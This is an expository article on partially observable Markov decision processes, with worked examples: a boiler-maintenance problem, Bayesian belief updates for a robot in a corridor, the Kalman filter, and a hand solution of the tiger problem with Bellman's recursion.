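# Partially observable Markov decision processes: belief updating, value functions and planning with simulators

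## What a partially observable Markov decision process is

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of actions without seeing its situation directly. After each action, the agent receives an observation that is only probabilistically related to the true situation. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, lists uses in robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems, medical treatment planning and invasive species management.

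A household with an old boiler and twelve weeks of winter ahead faces a small problem of this kind. The boiler is either sound or worn, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. A worn boiler usually rattles, but a sound one sometimes does too, because of air in the pipes. Each week the household can run the boiler, have a technician inspect it, or pay for a repair. Running a worn boiler wastes gas, and repairing a sound one wastes money. An inspection costs a fee and leaves the house without heating for a week, and its result may not change the decision. Industrial versions of this problem are classic POMDPs. Spaan gives the examples of machine parts and bridge sections. Inspecting them means stopping the machine or closing the bridge, and the inspection still misses some flaws.

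### The parts of the model

A state, written $s$, describes everything about the world that affects what happens next. The set $S$ of states has two members here, sound and worn. The set $A$ of actions has three: run, inspect and repair. The set $O$ of observations has two, quiet and rattle.

Three functions connect these sets. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The observation probability $Z(o \mid a,s')$ is the chance of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ brings the world to state $s'$. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. The boiler example uses the following invented figures.

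| Action | Reward if sound / if worn | Chance of being worn afterwards, from sound / from worn | Chance of a rattle, if now sound / if now worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 / 2 | 0.1 / 1 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Inspect | −1 / −1 | 0 / 1 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Repair | −15 / −15 | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

Inspection doesn't change the boiler, but it makes the sound much more informative because the technician listens with the cover off. The model has no special category for actions that only gather information. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, treat this as one of the model's main attractions. They point out that in general every action both changes the world and yields information, and the agent judges both effects by the same measure. Their example is a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

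The partial observability is in the last column of the table. Spaan traces it to two sources. Sensors can be noisy, so that one state gives different readings at different times, as the boiler does, or they can sense only part of the world, so that several states give the same reading. If a sound boiler and a worn one rattled equally often, the rattling would give no information about the boiler's condition.

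"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $T$, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a boiler's age affected how fast it wears out, the state would have to include its age. A plain Markov decision process (MDP) is the same model with a fully observable state. In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) borrows an older picture of an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads and adds fog over the pond to represent partial observability.

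Three more items complete the model. The initial belief $b_0$ gives the probability of each state before anything has happened, say 0.9 for sound and 0.1 for worn. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the agent plans for, here twelve. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is optional: it multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the agent simply adds its rewards up. The whole model is then the tuple

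$$(S, A, O, T, Z, R, b_0, H, \gamma).$$

*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) uses the same nine parts, with $D$ for the horizon.

Here the observation depends on the action and on the state reached, following the convention of Kaelbling and colleagues. Some authors let the agent observe first and then act, or let the observation depend on the state the agent has just left. These conventions can model the same problems, since a larger state space can absorb the difference. Authors also differ on whether to count time steps forwards or backwards. Here $t$ is the number of steps left, so the household makes its first decision at $t = 12$ and its last at $t = 1$.

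As an example of one turn of the cycle, suppose the boiler is in fact sound at $t = 12$. The household decides to run it and earns a reward of 10. During the week the boiler wears out, which had a probability of 0.1. The model then draws an observation for the action run and the new state worn, which is a rattle with probability 0.8 and quiet with probability 0.2. Suppose it is quiet. The probability of wear followed by quiet was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The boiler is now worn, but the household has heard nothing unusual, and eleven steps remain.

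The household also must not be able to infer the state from the reward, so we can imagine that its gas bill doesn't arrive until spring. In this formulation, anything the agent is meant to learn from must be part of the observation, and the reward is used only as a score. Some authors also include past rewards in the agent's record.

### Histories, policies and beliefs

What the agent has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. After $k$ steps this is

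$$h_k = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_k, o_k),$$

where the subscripts count forward from the start, so that $t = H - k$ steps remain. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. It differs from a plan in the everyday sense, a fixed list of things to do, because it covers whatever may turn up on the way.

Letting the action depend on the latest observation alone would be simpler, but the household would then have to treat a first rattle exactly like a fifth rattle in a row. Spaan gives a starker example from Singh and colleagues (1994). A world has two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of $r$, while the other action leaves it where it is and gives a reward of $-r$. The action that works in one state fails in the other. Take $r = 1$ and ten steps without discounting. An agent that saw the state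 would earn 10. An agent that reacts only to the latest observation always chooses the same action, because both states look the same to it. At best it crosses once and then fails nine times, for a total of −8. Choosing by coin toss at every step raises the average total to 0. An agent that remembers its own last action can alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8, because only its first step can fail.

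The observations in this example are useless, so the agent benefits only from remembering its own actions. The gap widens with each additional step and as $r$ increases. This illustrates the warning in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) that even the best memoryless policy can perform arbitrarily badly.

Remembering everything is expensive, however. With three actions and two observations there are six possible outcomes per week, and by the last decision of the winter the household could have any of $6^{11}$, or about 363 million, histories behind it. The way out is the belief, the probability distribution over states given the history:

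$$b(s) = \Pr(s \mid b_0, h).$$

For the boiler a belief comes down to one number, the probability that it is worn. Bayes' rule computes the new belief from the old one, the action and the observation, so the agent can throw the history away as it goes. It loses nothing by doing so. Two households with different histories but the same belief, and the same number of weeks to go, face the same future and can follow the same policy. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. A policy can therefore take the belief as its input,

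$$a = \pi_t(b),$$

with one rule $\pi_t$ for each number of steps to go.

The belief has to be a whole distribution because a best guess leaves out how sure the agent is. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Many engineering methods use a single estimate with a margin of error, which cannot represent this belief.

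A POMDP assumes that the agent has a correct model. The agent knows $T$, $Z$ and $R$ from the start and is uncertain only about the state. Monahan uses this assumption to distinguish POMDPs from related work in which the decision maker has to learn the transition probabilities.

### Value and the number of steps left

To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does. The value function $V$ gives the expected total reward from a belief with $t$ steps to go:

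$$V_t^{\pi}(b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i \;\Big|\; b,\ \text{follow } \pi\Big],$$

where $r_i$ is the reward on the $i$-th of the remaining steps and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. The action-value function $Q$ gives the expected total reward from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q_t^{\pi}(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i \;\Big|\; b,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\Big].$$

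An asterisk in place of $\pi$ means that the agent follows the best possible policy. An agent that knows $Q_t^*$ can follow this policy by picking the action with the highest $Q_t^*$. Computing $Q_t^*$ for every belief is harder, and Bellman's recursion does it by working backwards from the last step.

Some values for the boiler can be calculated without recursion. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, the household is certain that the boiler is worn, and three weeks remain. Running it to the end earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Repairing it first costs 15 and leaves two weeks with a boiler that starts out sound. The first of these weeks earns 10. In the second, the boiler is still sound with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The total is −15 + 10 + 9.2 = 4.2, so the repair is not worthwhile. With four weeks left, running the boiler to the end earns 8. Repairing it first now leaves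 three weeks of use, and the third adds an expected 8.48, which brings the total to 12.68. The best action therefore changes with the number of weeks left, even though the belief is the same.

A policy with a finite horizon needs a separate rule for each $t$ because information is useful only if the agent has time left to act on it. On the last step, the agent gains nothing from what it would learn by inspecting. With an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, the agent always has infinitely many steps left, so a single rule that doesn't depend on $t$ can be optimal.

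With the same figures, an agent that acts on its best guess can choose the wrong action. Suppose four weeks remain and the household puts the probability of a worn boiler at 0.6. The boiler is more likely worn than sound, and repair is the right action if it is certainly worn. But a sound boiler run for four weeks earns 35.5 on average and a worn one earns 8, so running has an expected value of 0.4 × 35.5 + 0.6 × 8, or about 19, against 12.68 for a repair. Repair has the higher expected value only when the probability of wear exceeds 0.83.

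### Origins

The model comes from control theory and operations research. Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and lists Karl Johan Åström among those who set up the finite-horizon problem soon afterwards. Cassandra and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for the fact that the belief is itself a Markov process, so a planner can use the current belief and ignore earlier ones. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) illustrated the model with a machine-maintenance problem. It proved that with finitely many steps to go, the best achievable value is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the belief, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined into a bowl. It also outlined an algorithm that exploits this shape. Artificial intelligence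 researchers took up the model in the 1990s, when planning systems in their field mostly assumed that the results of actions were certain. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced the operations-research methods to the field, first in a 1994 paper and then at length in 1998, and added a faster exact algorithm of their own.

### Explicit models and simulators

These methods work on models small enough to write out as tables. The boiler needs twelve transition probabilities, but a model with a million states and three actions needs three trillion. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) started from this problem in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. They assumed that the planner has a simulator instead of tables, which they also call a generative model and describe as a "black box".

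An explicit model consists of functions that return numbers. Given an action, a state and an observation, it returns $Z(o \mid a,s')$, for example 0.8. A simulator $G$ takes a state and an action and returns one sampled outcome,

$$(s', o, r) \sim G(s,a),$$

without revealing how probable that outcome was. Call it again with the same input and a different outcome may appear.

Going from an explicit model to a simulator is easy. JuliaPOMDP's *Simulation Standard*, part of the documentation of a widely usable software library for POMDPs, does it in three lines of code that draw the next state from its distribution, draw the observation from its own, and look up the reward. The opposite direction can be close to impossible, even for someone who has the simulator's source code. Write $u$ for all the random numbers that a program uses in one step, and $g$ for the fixed calculation that it performs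 on them. The probability of an outcome is then

$$\Pr(s',o \mid s,a) = \sum_{u \,:\, g(s,a,u) = (s',o)} \Pr(u),$$

a sum over every set of random numbers that would have led to the same place. Suppose that fifty coin flips decide what the characters in a video game do between one screen and the next. To run the game, the computer flips the fifty coins once and draws the picture. To find the probability of a given screen by brute force, it would have to go through $2^{50}$ combinations, about a thousand trillion, and see which of them produce that screen. A physics engine with random variation in friction and contact forces raises the same difficulty, with continuous quantities in place of coins.

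One can also estimate the probability of an observation by running the simulator many times and counting how often the observation occurs. This works well for the boiler. In ten thousand simulated weeks with a worn boiler, the frequency of rattles will be within about one percentage point of 0.8. The method fails when there are too many possible observations. A picture of ten by ten squares, each black or white, has $2^{100}$ possible forms, or about $10^{30}$, so the one the agent has just seen may never come up in the simulations.

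A simulator still lets a planner start from any state as often as it needs to, which real life does not allow. It also shows the planner the true state during planning, though the state will be hidden when the controller acts. Kearns and colleagues admit that this may look unreasonably generous for a problem about hidden states, but they defend it with the example of an elevator control system. A simulator used to design the system can track every passenger waiting on every floor, while the finished controller will know only which call buttons people have pressed.

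Some calculations need explicit probabilities more than others. $V$ and $Q$ are averages, so they can be estimated from samples. Bayes' rule is harder to apply without explicit probabilities, because it uses the probability of the observation just received in each possible state, which is a value of $Z$. A problem can also mix the two kinds of model, with some parts explicit and others only sampled, as JuliaPOMDP's *Defining POMDPs and MDPs* notes. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) studies planners of this mixed type, which sample their transitions but need an explicit $Z$ to weight the sample states that represent the belief. For continuous observations, $Z$ is a probability density, which a planner may have to learn if nobody can supply it. *VOiLA* (2026), a method for robots, trains one component to generate observations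 and a separate one to score how likely an observation is.

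## A robot in a corridor: updating a belief with Bayes' rule

A robot is somewhere in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three cells look the same. The robot can try to move east or west. With probability 0.9 it moves as intended, and otherwise it moves one cell the other way. If a wall is in its path, it stays where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues use this corridor to show how a belief changes as an agent moves and observes.

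At the start the robot knows only that it is not at the goal, so it gives each of the other three cells a probability of one third, and its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It tries twice to move east and does not see the goal either time. Kaelbling and colleagues give the beliefs after the first and second attempts as (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450) and (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

### Prediction and correction

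Each update has two steps. Prediction works out where the action has probably taken the robot, ignoring what it observes on arrival. To be in state $s'$ now, the robot must have been in some state $s$ before and moved from there to $s'$. Adding up over all the places it could have come from gives the predicted belief:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

After the first move east, the robot is in cell 1 if it slipped back from cell 2, or if it slipped in cell 1 and hit the west wall, with probability 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.067. It is in cell 2 only if it moved there from cell 1, with probability 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300. It is at the goal if it moved successfully from cell 2 or slipped from cell 4, with probability 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.333. It is in cell 4 if it started there and pushed against the east wall, with probability 0.300.

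The correction step then accounts for the observation. By Bayes' rule, a state's probability after an observation is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by the probability of making that observation in that state. So the robot multiplies each $\bar b(s')$ by $Z(o \mid a,s')$. For the observation "no goal", $Z$ is 1 in cells 1, 2 and 4 and 0 in cell 3. The products no longer add up to 1, so the robot divides each by their sum.

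| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Prediction, first move east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 1 |
| Multiplied by $Z$(no goal) | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.667 |
| New belief | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 1 |
| Prediction, second move east | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 1 |
| Multiplied by $Z$(no goal) | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.550 |
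| New belief | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 | 1 |

Cell 4 gains probability because a robot that started west of the goal would very likely have reached it by now, while a robot in cell 4 would have spent both moves pushing against the wall. The robot should now move west, which under the last belief reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.736 + 0.1 × 0.164, or about 0.68, compared with 0.22 for another move east. It can never completely rule out cells 1 and 2, however, because repeated slips could have kept it there.

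Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, write the whole update as a function $\tau$ of the old belief, the action and the observation. With $b' = \tau(b,a,o)$, the two steps combine into

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid a,s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator, called the normaliser, is

$$\Pr(o \mid b,a) = \sum_{s'} Z(o \mid a,s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

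Dividing by the normaliser makes the probabilities sum to 1. The normaliser is also the probability that the agent would have given to the observation $o$ just before receiving it. In the corridor, the robot could calculate before its first move that it would see the goal with probability 0.333 and not see it with probability 0.667, which is the sum in the table.

A planner needs these probabilities because it has to consider observations that have not happened yet. From the initial belief, moving east leads to the belief (0, 0, 1, 0) with probability 0.333 and to (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450) with probability 0.667. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is the predicted belief (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). The agent expects to learn something from the observation, but it cannot expect the probability of any particular cell to rise or fall, on average, from its predicted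 value.

The goal sensor makes no mistakes, so correction here either keeps a cell's probability or removes it. With a noisy sensor, correction shifts probability more gently. Spaan describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 cells with three identical doors. The robot starts with no idea where it is, and its door sensor is right nine times out of ten. If each door takes up one cell, then after one move and a "door" reading, each of the three door cells has a probability of 0.18 and each of the other 23 has 0.02. The robot is therefore in front of a door with probability 0.54, but it can't yet tell which one. Another move and another "door" reading narrow this down, because the gaps between the doors differ. After a third move the sensor reads "corridor", and the belief spreads out again, because the distance the robot travels is uncertain and most of the corridor would give that reading.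 An agent can thus be less sure of its state after an update than before it.

### Why the agent can discard its history

The second update in the table used no information about the past except the belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). We can check that this lost nothing by calculating the same result from the full history. Three possible starting cells and two outcomes per move make twelve paths, and six of them avoid the goal both times. One of these ends in cell 4, with probability 0.333 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.270. Two end in cell 2, with a total probability of 0.060, and three end in cell 1, with a total of 0.037. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, 0.367, gives 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100, as in the table. The sum is also the product of the two normalisers, 0.667 × 0.550, which is the probability of the whole sequence of observations. After twenty moves there would be more than three million paths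 to add up, but each belief update would take no more work than the first.

The general proof uses the Markov assumption. Take any history $h$ and let $b$ be the belief that it produces.

1. Suppose the agent now takes action $a$. The probability of the next state given $h$ is $\sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s,h,a)\Pr(s \mid h,a)$. By the Markov assumption, $\Pr(s' \mid s,h,a)$ is simply $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent chose $a$ using only $h$, so the choice adds no information about the state, and $\Pr(s \mid h,a)$ is $b(s)$. The prediction therefore depends on $h$ only through $b$.
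2. The next observation depends only on $a$ and $s'$. Its probability is the normaliser $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$, which also contains no trace of $h$ apart from $b$.
3. The next belief is $\tau(b,a,o)$. If two histories have the same belief, the same action and observation will take them to the same new belief, and steps 1 and 2 apply again. Repeating this up to the horizon shows that both histories give the same probabilities to every future sequence of observations, whatever policy the agent follows from now on.
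4. The expected reward for the next action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, so the expected total reward is the same as well. Whatever policy is best after one history is also best after the other.

A policy that uses only the belief and the number of steps left can therefore obtain as much reward as one that uses the full history of actions and observations. An appendix to *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves the result in much the same way. Besides Åström, Spaan cites work by Stratonovich in 1960 and Dynkin in 1965 for the use of beliefs in control.

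Other summaries of the history can work as well as the belief. According to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a summary is good enough for optimal control if it can be used to calculate the expected reward of each action and to predict the summary's own next value. The belief meets both conditions, but some problems, including certain kinds of machine repair, allow a simpler summary. For example, if a machine gave no observations between repairs, the number of weeks since the last repair would be enough.

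### When the model or the initial belief is wrong

The proof assumes that $T$, $Z$ and the initial belief are correct. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that only then are the numbers in the belief the true probabilities of being in each state. With a wrong model, the update still produces numbers that add up to 1 and look no different from correct probabilities.

Suppose the robot is in cell 2, but somebody tells it that it is in cell 1 and it accepts this with certainty, so its initial belief is (1, 0, 0, 0). It moves east and sees the goal. The predicted belief after the move is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), but the probability of seeing the goal is 0 in cells 1, 2 and 4. Every product is therefore zero, and so is the normaliser. The update requires dividing zero by zero, so the robot cannot compute a belief even though it has just seen the only landmark in the corridor.

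When this happens, the program in the *Beliefs* chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) returns equal probabilities for all states. In the corridor this means (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which lets the robot carry on but ignores what it has just seen. It is better to prevent the problem, and Kochenderfer and colleagues advise against giving any observation a probability of zero, in case the belief or the model is wrong. If the robot had started with (0.98, 0.01, 0, 0.01), the prediction would have given the goal a probability of 0.01, and seeing the goal would have produced the correct belief (0, 0, 1, 0).

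Excessive certainty can also do harm without causing an error message. If the robot instead starts in cell 4, again certain that it is in cell 1, and keeps trying to move east, it stays against the wall and sees no goal unless it slips. Under its model, it could only have reached cell 4 by passing through the goal, which it would have noticed. Cell 4 therefore keeps a probability of exactly zero for as long as the robot doesn't see the goal. The only warning is in the normalisers. After six moves their product is 0.004, which is the probability of the six observations under the robot's initial belief. Starting from cell 4, the same observations have a probability of 0.53. If the robot had started with the belief (0.98, 0.01, 0, 0.01), it would now give cell 4 a probability of 0.59.

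The initial belief is wrong in these examples, but a wrong $T$ or $Z$ can cause the same failures. When a model is doubtful, Kochenderfer and colleagues recommend a simpler one with more spread-out probabilities. The agent then reaches conclusions more slowly, which is a drawback if the original model was right.

### The cost of an exact update

Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, writes the update with matrices. If $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, with a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and $D_o$ is a diagonal matrix of the observation probabilities $Z(o \mid a,s')$, then

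$$b' = \frac{D_o P_a^{\top} b}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

In this form, prediction multiplies the belief by a matrix with $|S|^2$ entries, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and correction takes only $|S|$ multiplications. The total number of multiplications is therefore of order $|S|^2$. Prediction takes sixteen multiplications in the corridor and would take a trillion with a million states.

Many problems take less work than this because most transitions are impossible. In the corridor, a move from any cell can end in only two places, so a program that skips the zero probabilities needs eight multiplications. If each state has only a few possible successors, the work grows in proportion to the number of states. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that roboticists were updating beliefs over a million states in real time by 1999. Computing an exactly optimal policy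 is much harder, and the same paper puts the limit for that at a few dozen states.

Skipping zeros doesn't help when there are so many states that the agent cannot store the belief. A state made up of twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million possible values, and one made up of forty has about a trillion. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) reports that the time for an exact update and the memory for the belief are both exponential in the number of such variables.

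Sampling avoids much of this work. Ross and colleagues note that computing the probability of one observation exactly takes $|S|^2$ operations, while the number of operations needed to sample an observation grows only with the logarithms of the numbers of states and observations. For prediction, running the simulator on a state drawn from the belief gives a sample from $\bar b$. Correction still requires the numerical value of $Z(o \mid a,s')$.

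### Continuous states and the Kalman filter

If the state is continuous, such as a position in metres, the sum in the prediction step becomes an integral, which usually has no simple solution. An important exception is the linear-Gaussian case, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the observation is a linear function of the next state, and both include noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve). A belief that starts out normal then stays normal after every update, so the agent only has to track its mean and variance. This exact method is called the Kalman filter, after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who published it in 1960.

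In one dimension, let the belief have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The robot moves by $a$ metres, with a random error of variance $q$. Prediction moves the mean and adds the variances:

$$\bar\mu = \mu + a, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + q.$$

A sensor then measures the position with an error of variance $r$ and gives the reading $o$. Correction multiplies the predicted bell curve by the observation density, which is another bell curve, and rescales the result:

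$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + r}, \qquad \mu' = \bar\mu + K(o - \bar\mu), \qquad \sigma'^2 = (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2.$$

The Kalman gain $K$ sets how far the mean moves towards the reading. It is close to 1 when the sensor is much more precise than the prediction, and close to 0 when the sensor is much less precise.

Suppose the robot believes it is 10 metres along a corridor, with a variance of 3. It drives 5 metres with an error variance of 1, so the prediction has mean 15 and variance 4. The sensor, which also has an error variance of 1, reads 16. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The new mean is 15 + 0.8 × (16 − 15) = 15.8, and the new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The standard deviation rose from 1.7 metres to 2 during the drive and fell to 0.9 after the reading.

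The normaliser is now a probability density. Before the reading, the robot expected a value from a normal distribution with mean 15 and variance 4 + 1 = 5, whose density at 16 is about 0.16 per metre. This density is never exactly zero, so in theory the filter cannot fail as the four-cell robot did. But the variance of the updated belief doesn't depend on the reading, so the robot is as confident after an absurd reading as after a sensible one. If the sensor had read 30, where the density is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per metre, the same formulas would have moved the mean to 27 and still given a variance of 0.8.

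Repeated readings can make this worse. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe an autonomous car that waits at a traffic light while its filter keeps running. With the sensor above and no movement, a hundred more readings would reduce the variance to about 0.01, a standard deviation of ten centimetres. That variance is correct if the errors are independent. But if something nearby shifts every reading by a metre, the car's estimate ends up about ten standard deviations from its true position, and readings taken after it drives off will conflict with its belief. They suggest keeping the variance above a fixed minimum.

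A single bell curve also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a robot that could be at any of three doors. When movements or sensors are nonlinear, the extended Kalman filter replaces the true functions with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that it is fast and often works well, but it still produces only one peak. A particle filter can represent several. The agent simulates each particle one step forward, then either weights it by the observation density or, if observations are discrete, keeps only particles whose simulated observation matches the real one.

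## The tiger problem: computing the best plan with Bellman's recursion

An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agent receives 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, but the agent hears it on the correct side only 85% of the time. Opening either door resets the problem by placing the tiger behind one of the two doors at random, and what the agent hears at that moment gives no information about the tiger's location. Kaelbling and colleagues use this problem to show what optimal plans look like, and it is small enough to solve by hand.

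Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Hearing the tiger once on the left raises $p$ to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises $p$ to 0.97. A sound on the right cancels a sound on the left, so $p$ depends only on the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds since the last reset. These values of $p$ come from Bayes' rule, which doesn't determine when the agent should stop listening.

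### Bellman's recursion

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ and has $t$ steps to go. Its value is the expected reward of the next action plus the expected value of the $t-1$ steps after that. Those later steps start from a belief that depends on the next observation, so their value is an average over observations:

$$V_t^{\pi}(b) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}^{\pi}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big), \qquad a = \pi_t(b).$$

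The recursion starts from $V_0^{\pi} = 0$, because an agent with no steps left receives no more reward. The function $\tau$ is the belief update, and $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ is its normaliser.

One two-step policy is to listen once and then open the door opposite the sound. Starting from an even belief, the agent is 85% sure of the tiger's location after either reading, so opening the door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. Listening has a reward of −1, so the policy's value is −7.5.

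To find the best policy, the agent compares the actions at each step:

$$Q_t(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}\big(\tau(b,a,o)\big), \qquad V_t(b) = \max_a Q_t(b,a), \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

Here $Q_t$ and $V_t$ without a superscript are the optimal functions. The recursion is named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. It works because the agent will know the observation before it has to act again, so the agent can choose the best continuation for each observation separately, without revising the values already computed for shorter horizons.

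If the agent's model is correct, the first term is the reward the agent will actually earn on average. Kaelbling and colleagues make this point in answer to the worry that the term rewards the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state.

A planner can apply the recursion forwards from a single belief, branching on every action and every observation. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) call the result a belief tree in *DESPOT*, and its size grows as $(|A||O|)^t$. The tiger problem has six branches per step, so the tree has 216 leaves after three steps. The planner can also work backwards, computing $V_1$, then $V_2$, then $V_3$, each for all beliefs at once. This takes more thought, but it gives a complete policy.

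### One, two and three steps to go

All the values below are without discounting. With one step to go, listening is worth −1 at every belief. Opening the right door is worth

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100,$$

and opening the left door is worth $10 - 110p$. Opening the right door equals listening when $110p - 100 = -1$, that is, at $p = 0.90$. By symmetry, opening the left door is best below $p = 0.10$. In between, the agent listens, although it has no time left to use what it hears. Listening is simply the cheapest action available. From an even belief $V_1 = -1$, whereas opening a door at random would lose 45 on average.

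With two steps to go, opening a door resets the belief to 0.5 and leaves one step, which is worth −1. Opening the right door first is therefore worth $110p - 101$. Listening first takes more work, because the last action can depend on the sound. Suppose the agent plans to open the right door if it hears the tiger on the left, and otherwise to listen again. It hears the tiger on the left and is right about it with probability $0.85p$, and it is misled with probability $0.15(1-p)$. The plan is worth

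$$-1 + \underbrace{10 \times 0.85p - 100 \times 0.15(1-p)}_{\text{hears left, opens right}} - \underbrace{\big(0.15p + 0.85(1-p)\big)}_{\text{hears right, listens}} = 24.2p - 16.85.$$

The normaliser has disappeared from the calculation. Each observation's probability multiplies a belief that the update has just divided by the same number. Working out the other plans in the same way leaves five that are best somewhere:

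| First action | If it hears left | If it hears right | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best for $p$ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | Open left | Open left | −101 | 9 | 0 and 0.02 |
| Listen | Listen | Open left | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 and 0.39 |
| Listen | Listen | Listen | −2 | −2 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| Listen | Open right | Listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 and 0.98 |
| Listen | Open right | Open right | 9 | −101 | 0.98 and 1 |

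The thresholds are the points where neighbouring plans have the same value. Listening twice is worth −2, and $24.2p - 16.85 = -2$ at $p = 0.614$. Listening once and then opening the right-hand door regardless of the observation is worth $110p - 101$, which overtakes $24.2p - 16.85$ at $p = 0.981$. The lower thresholds follow by symmetry.

Kaelbling and colleagues report that the optimal two-step plan never opens a door first. But when the agent is nearly certain where the tiger is, opening a door first is equally good. Opening the right door and then listening is worth $110p - 101$, the same as listening and then opening that door regardless of the sound. Both plans open the door once and listen once, for a reward of $-1$, without using what the agent hears. With any discounting, a nearly certain agent does better to open the door first, because the expected gain comes sooner.

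At an even belief, $V_2 = -2$. One reading moves the belief only to 0.85 or 0.15, which is not enough to justify opening a door on the last step.

A third step makes the problem profitable. If the agent starts at 0.5 and listens, it has two steps left and a belief of 0.85 or 0.15. Both are worth 24.2 × 0.85 − 16.85 = 3.72, so

$$V_3(0.5) = -1 + 3.72 = 2.72.$$

This value comes from listening twice, opening a door if the two readings agree, and otherwise listening again. Both readings are correct with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225. The expected total reward is −2 + 7.225 − 2.25 − 0.255 = 2.72, where the last term accounts for the third reading taken when the first two conflict. At this horizon, too, listening is an optimal first action at every belief.

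### Four steps and more

With four steps to go, the agent opens a door immediately if its belief is below 0.067 or above 0.933. Doing so leaves three steps for a new round, which is worth 2.72, so a fairly confident agent gains by finishing the current round quickly. Between those two thresholds, the agent listens first and then follows one of three plans, depending on whether its belief before listening was below 0.386, between 0.386 and 0.614, or above 0.614.

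With four steps, the value from an even belief falls to 2.42. The extra step lowers the value only because the agent must act at every step and can't stop early. The best plan is to listen three times and open a door only if all three readings agree. With five steps, the value rises to 3.61.

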